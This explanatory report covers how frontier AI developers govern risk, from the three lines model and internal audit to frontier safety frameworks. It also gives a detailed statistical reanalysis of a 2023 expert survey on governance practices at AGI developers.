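# Survey and rating evidence on how frontier AI developers govern risk

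## What is risk governance at an AI developer, and what evidence is there about it?

Risk governance is the set of roles, committees, reporting lines and checks that an organisation uses to make and verify decisions about risk. It is narrower than risk management, which also includes the technical work of finding, estimating and reducing risks. For example, testing whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon is part of risk management, while risk governance covers who reads the result and who can stop a launch because of it. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2023, researchers have asked experts which governance structures these companies should have, and independent groups have scored what the companies document.

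These structures are older than the AI industry. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal auditing to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Most of the other structures spread through banking, where regulators pressed for them after the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

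### A decision to release a model

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to release it in three weeks. Its testers find it clearly better than its predecessor at finding security holes in software. The safeguards stop most, but not all, attempts at misuse. Someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

Many companies outside AI use the three lines model to divide up the work on such a decision. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, in 2020 and updated it in September 2024. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who would fill the model's roles at an AI company, and the example follows his allocation.

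The first line is the people who build the model, who also manage its risks. At a research company, the research lead has the lowest level of responsibility, and an executive such as the chief technology officer has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between two executives, because that dilutes it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, calls a person responsible for managing a particular risk a "risk owner". Here the research lead owns the cyber risk. She orders the tests, gets the safeguards built and proposes the release.

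The second line advises and challenges the builders. It includes the risk team and usually the lawyers and compliance staff. They help the research lead write her risk assessment, and they may also tell her that it is wrong, for instance because the testers gave up on the hardest attacks after a day. The chief risk officer, the senior executive responsible for risk management, heads the risk team and, in Schuett's proposal, reports to both the chief executive and the board. Each company decides whether this officer can block a release or only object to it. The officer is still part of management, and the Institute of Internal Auditors describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", regardless of reporting lines.

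Enterprise risk management is a single organisation-wide system for managing all significant risks, often based on a standard such as ISO 31000. A central risk function is the standing unit that coordinates this system, so that the model's hacking skills, the theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and a lawsuit over its training data are all on the same list. A specialised safety team has a narrower remit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose remit was only catastrophic risks from frontier models.

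Now suppose the release goes ahead. Some weeks later the internal auditors, who are the third line and neither built the model nor advised on it, ask for the file. They want to know whether the company ran the tests its policy required, whether the risk team's objections reached the people who decided, and whether those people had reason to play down a bad result. Internal audit in this sense is a team independent of senior management that assesses whether risk management works and reports to the board. The board hires and dismisses its head, the chief audit executive, and the auditors should have free access to people and data. Writers on AI often use "internal audit" more loosely for any check a company carries out on itself, such as a safety team's review of its own company's model.

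Audits can take place before or after a launch and can cover more than paperwork. Gomez and colleagues consider annual, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous auditing, and they distinguish audits by their object. A model-level audit would check whether the cyber tests measured what the testers believed they measured. A system-level audit would examine whether the company's monitoring can catch a customer who uses the model to break into computer systems. A governance-level audit would look at who had the authority to approve the release and how objections reached senior management. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about models go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing and few people have the skills to test for them. Findings about governance last longer, since reporting lines change less often than models do.

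The board of directors sees little of this directly. If it has a risk committee, a permanent committee of directors that oversees risk management, the chief risk officer tells that committee that the new model's cyber risk is within the company's limits. The chief audit executive reports separately, typically to the board's audit committee, on how far the directors can trust that statement. Schuett's example is a report that the method for evaluating risks is flawed. The directors need both reports because most of them work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett cautions that many details of the case were not public and that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

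An outside firm can also do the auditor's work. In a third-party governance audit, the firm examines a developer's governance structures. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models instead, so they might confirm that a new model can break into a server without learning who approved its release. Outside auditors are more independent than employees, but they may lack context, the company may keep sensitive projects from them, and they see the company at only one moment in time. Schuett therefore recommends external audits in addition to an internal audit function.

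### How well the model works elsewhere

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of respondents who knew the three lines model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett looked for evidence that the model reduces risk but found no high-quality studies. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention.

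Critics of the model have pointed to several weaknesses, which the release example can illustrate. The research lead's career may depend on launching on time. The risk team may be too close to her, or know too little about the technology to contradict her, and it may not realise that it sees only the results she chose to pass on. With so many people checking, each may assume that somebody else has found the problem. Schuett takes these objections seriously but attributes most of them to particular implementations of the model. He also doubts that better evidence from banks would settle much, because AI developers are unusually research-heavy and their products pose broader risks. He acknowledges that his own case for the model rests largely on plausibility. Experts who recommend these structures to AI developers are therefore recommending established practice, but there is little evidence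 that it works even in the industries that already use it.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Outsiders mostly learn about a developer's risk governance from its frontier safety framework, the published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks center on conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and describes how it will test for that capability and which safeguards it will require once a model has it. Many developers add that they will halt deployment, or development itself, if they cannot put the safeguards in place. Frameworks usually also say who makes these decisions.

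METR introduced the concept of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own in September of that year. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* then gave developers a reference for writing such policies. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made a broader set of voluntary commitments, published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; archived in AGORA, 2024). They agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, to develop internal "accountability and governance frameworks", and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. The text doesn't prescribe a particular structure, so a company could meet the governance commitment without a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal auditor.

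Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul deadline explains many of these frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs before the summit.

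METR's collection also shows that developers would assign the release decision in the example to different people. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make it. Meta refers only to "a leadership team". At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

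Lawmakers have begun to build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, their internal governance practices, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation of that framework. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance about it. These duties closely resemble the three lines model, but the Code mentions an internal audit function only as optional.

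### Endorsement, commitment and practice

If experts agree that an internal auditor should check release decisions, that is endorsement. If a developer writes in its framework that an auditor will do so, that is a commitment. Practice is whether an auditor reviewed the new model and whether anybody acted on the findings. A developer may promise an audit that never happens, or employ auditors without mentioning them in public.

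Expert surveys measure endorsement. High agreement shows what informed people think developers should do, but it is not evidence of what any developer does.

Ratings of published documents are evidence of what developers have committed to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and they acknowledge the limits of this method. They took each document at face value, so they may have underrated developers with good internal practice and sparse documentation, and overrated those that write well but do not follow through. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They also scored only whether a commitment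 was present and could not judge the quality of the process behind it, so a developer can earn credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise to conduct it.

Company questionnaires can show more of what a company does in practice, because researchers can ask about arrangements it has never published. But the company is describing itself and can decline to reply, and outsiders usually can't check its answers.

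The best evidence on practice comes from audits and incident reports, but there is little of it. Gomez and colleagues found little sign that internal or external assurance at frontier developers yet covers company-wide governance or compliance with the frameworks. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that a third party would review roughly once a year whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the outcomes were good. Incident reports can show in detail who knew what and who decided, but they exist only where something has gone wrong and somebody has disclosed it, so they are a poor guide to ordinary releases.

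Commitments also change quickly, so a score applies only to the version of the document that was assessed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have published or updated fuller frameworks.

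Apart from the scorecards of the project AI Lab Watch, the main surveys and ratings are these:

- 2023: Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on best practices in safety and governance at companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence.
- 2024: SaferAI published its first ratings, for which it read all the public documents of each developer.
- 2025: Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on their frameworks alone, using 65 criteria.
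- July 2026: the Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, a rating that also takes in many aspects of safety outside the frameworks.

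## Which risk governance practices did experts endorse?

The most detailed evidence on endorsement comes from a spring 2023 survey of 51 experts on what developers should do to reduce risk, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023). All seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They hoped to speed up the process by which companies try different practices, some become accepted as best practice, standards bodies write these down, and legislators eventually adopt the standards.

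The questionnaire listed 50 practices, from testing models for dangerous capabilities to running background checks on directors. Six concern risk governance. A majority of respondents agreed with each of the six, but less strongly than they agreed with testing and risk assessment. A quarter had no view on enterprise risk management.

### How the survey worked

The researchers invited 92 people, and 55.4% replied. They first chose sectors (developers, academia, civil society and a mixed remainder that included government), then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise mainly by publications and professional role, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. This is a purposive sample, in which researchers pick people for what they know, not a random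 one. The percentages therefore describe the people who answered, and can't be used to calculate a margin of error for experts in general.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports that 25 respondents worked at developers, 13 in academia, 13 in civil society and none in government, though respondents could name more than one sector. About half of the experts were therefore judging how their own employers, or their employers' competitors, should organise themselves. The paper names the 33 respondents who gave permission, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord. Eleven of the 33 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI, so most of the 18 anonymous respondents probably worked at developers too.

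The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and the median respondent took 11 minutes to complete it. On 5 May the authors held an online workshop for the people they had invited. Twenty-one people attended. They discussed topics including obstacles to best practices, and received a reminder to fill in the survey.

Every statement had the form "AGI labs should ...". AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. "AGI labs" meant the companies trying to build such systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The authors also counted Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. The statements came from practices developers already followed or had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues.

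Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale: strongly disagree (−2), somewhat disagree (−1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) and strongly agree (2). They could also choose "I don't know", which the authors left out when they calculated means. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional, so between 12 and 15 people skipped each optional one. Four of the six governance statements were optional: those on the board risk committee, the chief risk officer, third-party governance audits and a public statement about governance structure. (The paper's appendix marks only 19 statements as optional and leaves the chief risk officer unmarked. But 38 people answered that statement, while all 51 answered every compulsory one, so it must be the twentieth.)

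### What the experts agreed on most and least

Experts endorsed almost all of the practices. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The mean rating across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". The only practice without majority support was notifying other developers before deploying a powerful model. Of the 38 people who rated it, 42.1% agreed and 28.9% chose the midpoint.

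Five practices had the highest means:

- assessing the risks of a powerful model before deploying it (1.90)
- testing models for dangerous capabilities (1.88)
- commissioning third-party audits of models (1.80)
- restricting how people can use powerful models (1.80)
- commissioning external red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses (1.76).

Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed with each of the five practices. For pre-deployment risk assessment, 47 of the 51 respondents strongly agreed, three somewhat agreed and one was neutral.

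Notifying other developers also had the lowest mean, at 0.44. The next lowest were not deploying models much more capable than any existing ones (0.64), letting researchers from other developers examine a model before deployment (0.72), notifying parties whom a model will harm (0.89) and notifying a state actor before deployment (0.90). The most opposed practice was not deploying much more capable models, but only six of 37 people disagreed with it. Because there was so little disagreement in the survey, the useful results are how strongly people agreed and how many could not answer.

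### The six statements on risk governance

The governance statements in the table are close paraphrases, because the definitions affect how to read the answers. The last row covers pre-deployment risk assessment for comparison.

| Practice | Developers should ... | Answers | Agree | "I don't know" | Agree, leaving out "I don't know" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement about governance structure | say publicly how they make high-stakes decisions about developing and deploying models | 38 | 86.8% | 2.6% | 89.2% | 1.38 |
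| Third-party governance audits | commission outside audits of their governance structures | 37 | 86.5% | 5.4% | 91.4% | 1.34 |
| Internal audit | have a team that assesses how effective risk management is, is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 0% | 86.3% | 1.29 |
| Board risk committee | have a permanent committee within the board that oversees risk management practices | 37 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 90.9% | 1.39 |
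| Chief risk officer | have a senior executive who is responsible for risk management | 38 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 88.2% | 1.38 |
| Enterprise risk management | implement a framework such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO 31000, tailored to AGI and focused mainly on the company's impact on society | 51 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 76.3% | 1.00 |
| *Pre-deployment risk assessment* | take extensive measures to identify, analyse and evaluate risks from powerful models before deploying them | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 98.0% | 1.90 |

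When all 50 statements are ranked by experts' mean rating, the board risk committee comes 26th, the chief risk officer 27th, the public statement 28th, third-party governance audits 31st, internal audit 36th and enterprise risk management 44th.

The "Agree" column combines strong and mild agreement, so it understates how much more support the top practices received than those lower on the list. Of the 51 respondents, 47 strongly agreed with pre-deployment risk assessment, but only 26 strongly agreed with internal audit. Similarly, 84.3% strongly agreed that outsiders should audit models, compared with 45.9% for outside audits of governance structures. Schuett and colleagues suggest this may be because governance audits are less well known.

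Some of the statements also set stricter requirements than others. The one on internal audit specifies that the team report to the board, so anyone who wanted it to report to the chief executive instead would have had to disagree or overlook that condition. The statement on the chief risk officer requires only that a senior executive be responsible for risk management. It doesn't specify whether that person reports to the board or can block a release, and both heavily affect what the officer can achieve. The statement on the board risk committee also doesn't specify how independent or technically competent its members should be. A developer could therefore satisfy both of these statements, which most of the experts endorsed, with a weak officer and a passive committee.

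Experts also supported dual control, which requires at least two people to make any critical decision, such as moving a model into production. This statement had a mean of 1.43, slightly higher than that of any of the six governance structures, and 84.2% of 38 respondents agreed with it. There was less support for treating internal deployments (such as using a new model to write the company's own code) like external ones, with a risk assessment beforehand. That statement had a mean of 0.97, and 77.8% of 36 respondents agreed with it.

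The statement on enterprise risk management had the highest "I don't know" rate of all 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents did not know what the term meant, and they suspect that the statement's two examples, a framework from the US standards agency NIST and ISO 31000, did not help. They wrote that they should have described the concept more accessibly. A similarly phrased statement, that developers should comply with information security standards, also gave two examples. It had a mean of 1.48, and 13.7% of respondents chose "I don't know". Experts in AI safety seem to have been more familiar with security standards than with corporate risk management.

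### What the percentages count

Two people could quote different figures for the same statement and both be right. Thirty-seven people answered the statement on the board risk committee:

- 20 strongly agreed
- 10 somewhat agreed
- 1 was neutral
- 2 strongly disagreed
- 4 did not know.

The published agreement rate of 81.1% is the share who agreed (30) among all 37 who answered. Without the four who did not know, the rate is 90.9% (30 of 33). The mean rating also leaves out those four and is (20 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × (−2)) ÷ 33 = 46 ÷ 33 = 1.39. The agreement rate and the mean in the paper's tables therefore cover different groups of people.

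Whether to count people who did not know matters much more for enterprise risk management. Of the 51 people who answered, 29 agreed, six were neutral, three disagreed and 13 did not know. The published agreement rate of 56.9% counts all 51. Among the 38 who had a view, the rate is 76.3% and the mean rating is 1.00. Unfamiliarity accounts for much of the weak result but not all of it, because the practice still ranks last among the six when people who did not know are excluded. Opposition accounts for very little, since only three people disagreed, the same number as for internal audit.

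Excluding "I don't know" answers also changes the order of the other practices. Internal audit drops from third to fifth among the six, while the board risk committee, which is far behind it in the published rates, rises to second. Internal audit's rate stays the same because nobody chose "I don't know" for it. The experts may have understood internal audit better than the other structures, or the statement may have given them enough to answer because it spelled out what the team would do.

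The optional statements also have missing answers, because 14 people skipped the one on the board risk committee and 13 skipped the one on the chief risk officer. Their reasons are unknown. Of the 51 people who took the survey, 44 said they supported internal audit, but only 30 said they supported a board risk committee and 30 a chief risk officer.

The published rate is the better measure of how many respondents would actively recommend a practice, but the rate among those with a view is more useful for judging whether informed people favour it. By either measure, internal audit has solid support, and the evidence for enterprise risk management is the weakest of the six. The differences among the other five are too small, and come from too many different groups of people, to support a ranking.

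### Developers' staff and the other respondents

Schuett and colleagues also compared the 25 respondents who worked at developers with the others. The comparison covers 47 of the 51 respondents, because the categories "other" and "prefer not to say" were too small to include. The numbers in brackets show how many people in each group gave a rating.

| Practice | Developers' staff, mean | Other respondents, mean |
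|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 1.12 (25) | 1.55 (22) |
| Enterprise risk management | 0.71 (17) | 1.24 (17) |
| Third-party governance audits | 1.30 (20) | 1.42 (12) |
| Board risk committee | 1.61 (18) | 1.08 (12) |
| Chief risk officer | 1.53 (19) | 1.25 (12) |
| Public statement about governance structure | 1.57 (21) | 1.31 (13) |

None of the differences in this table was statistically significant, and neither was any other difference between sectors on a single statement. The authors tested each statement separately and then corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 50 comparisons will look striking by chance. They also warn that tests on such small groups can miss real differences. The survey therefore can't establish whether people at developers are keener than the other group on a new committee or executive, or less keen on internal auditors who would check their work.

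The gaps also depend on a few people. Because the scale has only five points, the published means and standard errors are enough to work out which group the dissenters belonged to. For example, two people strongly disagreed (−2) with having a board risk committee. The standard error among the 18 developers' staff is 0.12, and it would be larger if even one of them had chosen −2. Among the 12 others it is 0.45, which is consistent with two such ratings. Without those two, the remaining ten average 1.70, slightly above the average for developers' staff.

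By the same reasoning, all three respondents who disagreed with internal audit worked at developers. Excluding them raises the mean among developers' employees from 1.12 to 1.45 (22 employees), close to the 1.55 among other respondents. All three respondents who disagreed with enterprise risk management also worked at developers, and excluding them raises the employees' mean from 0.71 to 1.21, compared with 1.24 among other respondents. So most of the developers' employees who had a view answered much as everyone else did, and a few objected. The survey did not ask for reasons, so it is unclear whether those who objected to internal audit thought it useless, too slow for a young company or badly described.

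Employees of developers were also slightly more likely to answer "I don't know". For enterprise risk management, eight of the 25 employees chose that answer, compared with five of the 22 other respondents.

There was a gap of similar size on the statement that developers should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Developers' staff gave it a mean of 1.36, while the others gave it 1.91. This difference was not significant either, but it bears more directly on release decisions than a difference over which committees exist.

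The paper's one firm conclusion about sectors is that developers' staff agreed more strongly with the list as a whole than academics or civil society did. It reports a mean of 1.54 for developers' staff, 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society, and says developers' staff differed significantly from both other groups. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's table of results by statement. The 50 means in that table average about 1.42 for developers' staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so developers' staff do not have the highest average.

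The reported test result for developers' staff and civil society also has a problem. The Mann–Whitney U test takes every pair of ratings with one from each group and counts how often the first is higher, so the result cannot exceed the number of pairs. If 25 people in one group and 13 in the other each rate 50 statements, there are at most 812,500 pairs, but the paper reports 1,106,715. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong. Until this is corrected, the claim that developers' staff endorse these practices most is best set aside.

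### What the list left out

The survey's 50 statements did not include the three lines model. They covered some of its parts (internal audit, the chief risk officer and, to some extent, enterprise risk management), but not how the model divides duties among them. Experts who agreed that a company should have auditors and a risk officer could still disagree about how to divide the work between them. The survey also had no statement on a central risk function. The closest statement was that developers should implement an enterprise risk management framework, but it did not specify which unit should run it.

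At the end of the survey, respondents proposed 50 practices that it had left out. One respondent suggested that developers should use the three lines model, under its older name, "Three Lines of Defense". A single suggestion is not evidence that experts as a group favour or reject the model. Most of the other proposals also came from one person each, but two respondents asked for an internal review board, and two asked for a merge-and-assist clause, in which a developer promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead.

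Several proposals dealt with power more directly than the survey's six governance statements, which mostly don't address whether anyone in the company can overrule the people who want to launch. One proposal was for controls to stop any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's governance process had found potentially harmful or illegal. Another was for an independent board with technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put benefits for society above profit. Others were for whistleblower protection and for a legal structure that would let the company give up profit for the benefit of society.

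In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be against four kinds of risk. One item combined board risk committees, chief risk officers, approval by several parties, ethics boards and internal audit teams. Depending on the kind of risk, 59% to 79% agreed that this package would reduce it effectively. The result supports governance structures in general but can't show which of them the experts valued. It also depends on the survey's instruction to imagine each measure as legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator.

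### How far developers were from the list in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, published in May 2023, compared the survey answers with public information about the companies. Based on that information, developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. The paper called this a noticeable gap and urged developers to seriously consider all three, along with a customised framework for enterprise risk management. It also noted that Article 9 of the proposed EU AI Act, on risk management, did not explicitly mention any of the four.

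From this they concluded that developers needed to improve their risk governance. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* found it hard to see how the survey's results could support that conclusion. The objection is fair with respect to the survey answers, which measure only endorsement, but the claim about the gap rests on the authors' own search of public documents.

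The remark describes a time before any developer had published a frontier safety framework and before the board crisis at OpenAI that November. By December 2025, practice was more mixed. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Naver 90% for their board risk committees, but seven of the twelve developers they rated scored zero on internal audit.

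## How firm is the expert consensus?

Almost everything known about which governance structures experts endorse comes from the 51 people who answered the 2023 questionnaire. Two outside experts have since reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy, and it discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. Both reviewers had doubts about who answered and what their agreement means, and Schuett and colleagues had anticipated several of these doubts in their own paper.

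### Who answered

Schuett and colleagues had to decide for themselves who counted as a leading expert, and they acknowledge in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that this probably favoured people they knew. One respondent, Robert Trager, listed the authors' employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, as his affiliation. The authors argue that the field is small, so their 92 invitations reached a large share of its leading experts.

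That is plausible if the field is the safety of advanced AI. But much of the expertise on audit departments and board committees lies in other professions. None of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named listed an affiliation with an audit firm, bank, airline or nuclear operator. Many respondents may never have worked with an internal auditor, which would fit with the finding that a quarter of all respondents had no view on enterprise risk management.

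The first reviewer, by contrast, worried mainly about who responded. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists "over-representation of safety-minded respondents" as a key limitation. The reviewer thought this especially important because so many respondents worked at developers. Most of the eleven Google DeepMind employees who gave their names, for example, are known for research on AI safety, ethics or policy. Their answers can't be taken to represent the views of executives with launch dates to meet, or of directors who would have to sit on the new committee.

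The inclusion of developers' employees doesn't explain the support for internal audit, however. Respondents from outside the developers rated it higher than the employees did, so support would be stronger without the employees. Support for the board risk committee and the chief risk officer would be weaker, although only 12 outsiders rated each of those. The researchers also collected names and opinions in separate forms, which gave employees less reason to answer as their employer would have liked.

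Of the 92 people invited, 41 never replied. Schuett and colleagues accept that people who answered may differ from those who did not, and they sent extra reminders in the last three days to limit the problem. Support for internal audit among everyone invited would have been 48% (44 of 92) if all 41 had rejected it, and 92% (85 of 92) if all 41 had endorsed it.

That range is wide, but its lower end is very unlikely. Internal audit would have had majority support among everyone invited if only three of the 41 who did not respond had agreed. The board risk committee would have needed 17 of 55 missing answers, since another 14 people skipped that statement. So it is very likely that most of the invited specialists favoured internal audit, and fairly likely that most favoured a board risk committee. The published rates of 86% and 81% are much less certain as estimates for the whole group.

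### What sampling error would allow

Small samples also vary by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how much, on the assumption that the respondents were a random sample from a large population of experts. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples and for percentages near 0 or 100. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of answers and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

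For internal audit, *p* is 44/51 and *n* is 51, which gives an interval of 83.7% ± 9.5 percentage points, or about 74% to 93%. The table compares these intervals with the range of agreement rates possible given the missing answers. "I don't know" counts as not agreeing, as in the published rates.

| Practice | Agreed | 95% Wilson interval | Possible range among all 92 people invited |
|---|---|---|---|
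| Internal audit | 44 of 51 | 74% to 93% | 48% to 92% |
| Board risk committee | 30 of 37 | 66% to 91% | 33% to 92% |
| Enterprise risk management | 29 of 51 | 43% to 69% | 32% to 76% |

Even on the generous assumption of random sampling, the survey can't establish that most experts would recommend enterprise risk management.

The assumption of random sampling is also false, since nobody has a full list of experts on AI governance, and Schuett and colleagues picked people by judgement. If they had invited 9,200 people in the same way and received 5,100 replies with the same split, the interval for internal audit would have narrowed to about one percentage point either side of 86%, but any bias from how they chose people, such as inviting those they knew, would have been just as large.

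The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but at least eleven respondents worked at the same company, and some respondents may have answered after discussing best practices at the authors' workshop. Colleagues who share an outlook add less information than the same number of strangers would. The Wilson intervals therefore understate the uncertainty about what experts in general think, by an amount nobody can calculate.

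### What the respondents agreed to

Survey respondents did not have to give anything up to agree with the statements. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, quote the first reviewer, who complained that the statements mostly capture agreement in principle and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". The same could be asked of internal audit, which takes up staff time and may produce written findings that management does not want.

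Schuett and colleagues accept that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, and they call this "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find ideas with broad support, which others could work out in detail. They ask readers to treat the answers as views on the general idea of each practice, leaving open why, how and when to apply it. By that standard the survey succeeded, but its results don't show which version of a practice a developer should adopt.

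Elsewhere in the paper, the authors suspect that general wording lowered support for releasing models in stages, or only through an interface the developer controls, because the right approach depends on context. Both explanations can be right, because a statement can be general in two ways. It can leave a term undefined, as in "appropriate safety restrictions", which almost anyone can accept because each reader decides what is appropriate. It can also apply to every powerful model, which makes it harder to accept because one good exception is enough to make a reader hesitate. The governance statements are somewhat general in both ways, since they would require every developer to have a particular structure but mostly leave its powers open.

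All 50 statements also recommended some form of caution or openness. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and a survey can't distinguish that habit from real conviction when every statement points the same way. The median respondent took 11 minutes, which is 22 seconds per statement for someone who answered only the 30 compulsory ones and 13 seconds for someone who answered all 50. Still, many respondents declined to judge enterprise risk management, and fewer than half agreed that developers should notify their rivals before a launch. Careless agreement may have inflated the percentages, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

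The questionnaire also had no question about respondents' reasons. One person may support an internal audit team to catch mistakes and another to reassure regulators, and they would want different teams. It also didn't specify a date. Schuett and colleagues note that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now or within two years, and others as within three to five years or as AGI approaches. Three to five years from the survey is 2026 to 2028, so people who read it that way would now expect developers to have these structures or to be setting them up. Those who read it as meaning when AGI approaches could still disagree about whether that time has come.

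The ratings also don't show which practice respondents would fund first, because a respondent could give every practice the highest rating. Ranking the practices by mean rating shows only how favorably respondents viewed each one on its own.

The second reviewer objected to the choice of statements. Some came from what developers already did or had announced, and about half of the respondents worked at developers, so those respondents were partly endorsing their own companies' practices. The reviewer recommended explicit criteria for including or excluding a practice. This is a good objection to the results on red teaming and dangerous capability tests, which leading developers already carried out in 2023. It is weaker for risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, since the authors found no public sign that developers had any of them. The bias the reviewer described may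 even help explain why these structures ranked below testing.

The authors' own views are a bigger concern for the findings on governance structures. Schuett had already argued in print that AI companies should adopt the three lines model and set up internal audit functions. He then led a survey that asked people, many of whom the team knew, whether they agreed with parts of that proposal. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published it with the questionnaire, code and data, which limits how far anyone could have steered the analysis. But it withheld respondents' sectors to protect their identities, so outsiders can't recheck the comparison between developers' staff and everyone else.

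As one reviewer objected, agreement with a practice also does not show that developers fall short of it. The authors looked for evidence of that gap in public documents, but they were inconsistent about what missing information meant. They found no public statement that Anthropic monitored how people used its models, yet wrote that they strongly suspected it did. For governance structures, they took the lack of a public statement as a sign that the structure did not exist. The second inference may well be right, since a company has more reason to publicise a new board committee than its routine monitoring. But it is doubtful for Microsoft and Meta, which as listed companies can be expected to have internal auditors, though these may never have looked at AI risk.

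### Do later surveys agree?

The closest follow-up is the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, which 76 of the 303 invited experts answered (25%). Its respondents came from a wider range of fields, including critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. This partly answers the complaint that the 2023 sample was too narrow. But the survey is not a fully independent check, because Noemi Dreksler was an author of both surveys, some named respondents took part in both, and half of its six authors were at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

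Respondents also answered a different question, rating on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce a particular kind of risk. Uuk and colleagues warn that rating a measure as effective does not mean endorsing it. Someone might think a measure works but is too expensive, or favour internal audit for general reasons while doubting that it does much to reduce discrimination.

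A pilot with 15 people listed the board risk committee, the chief risk officer and internal audit separately, but the main survey merged them into one governance package, so it could not compare them. The shares who thought the package effective (59% to 79%) are mostly below the shares who endorsed each of the three structures in 2023 (79% to 86%), even though respondents to the main survey were told to assume good execution. The questions differ too much for this to prove a decline in support, but it suggests that people are more cautious when they have to connect a committee to a specific harm.

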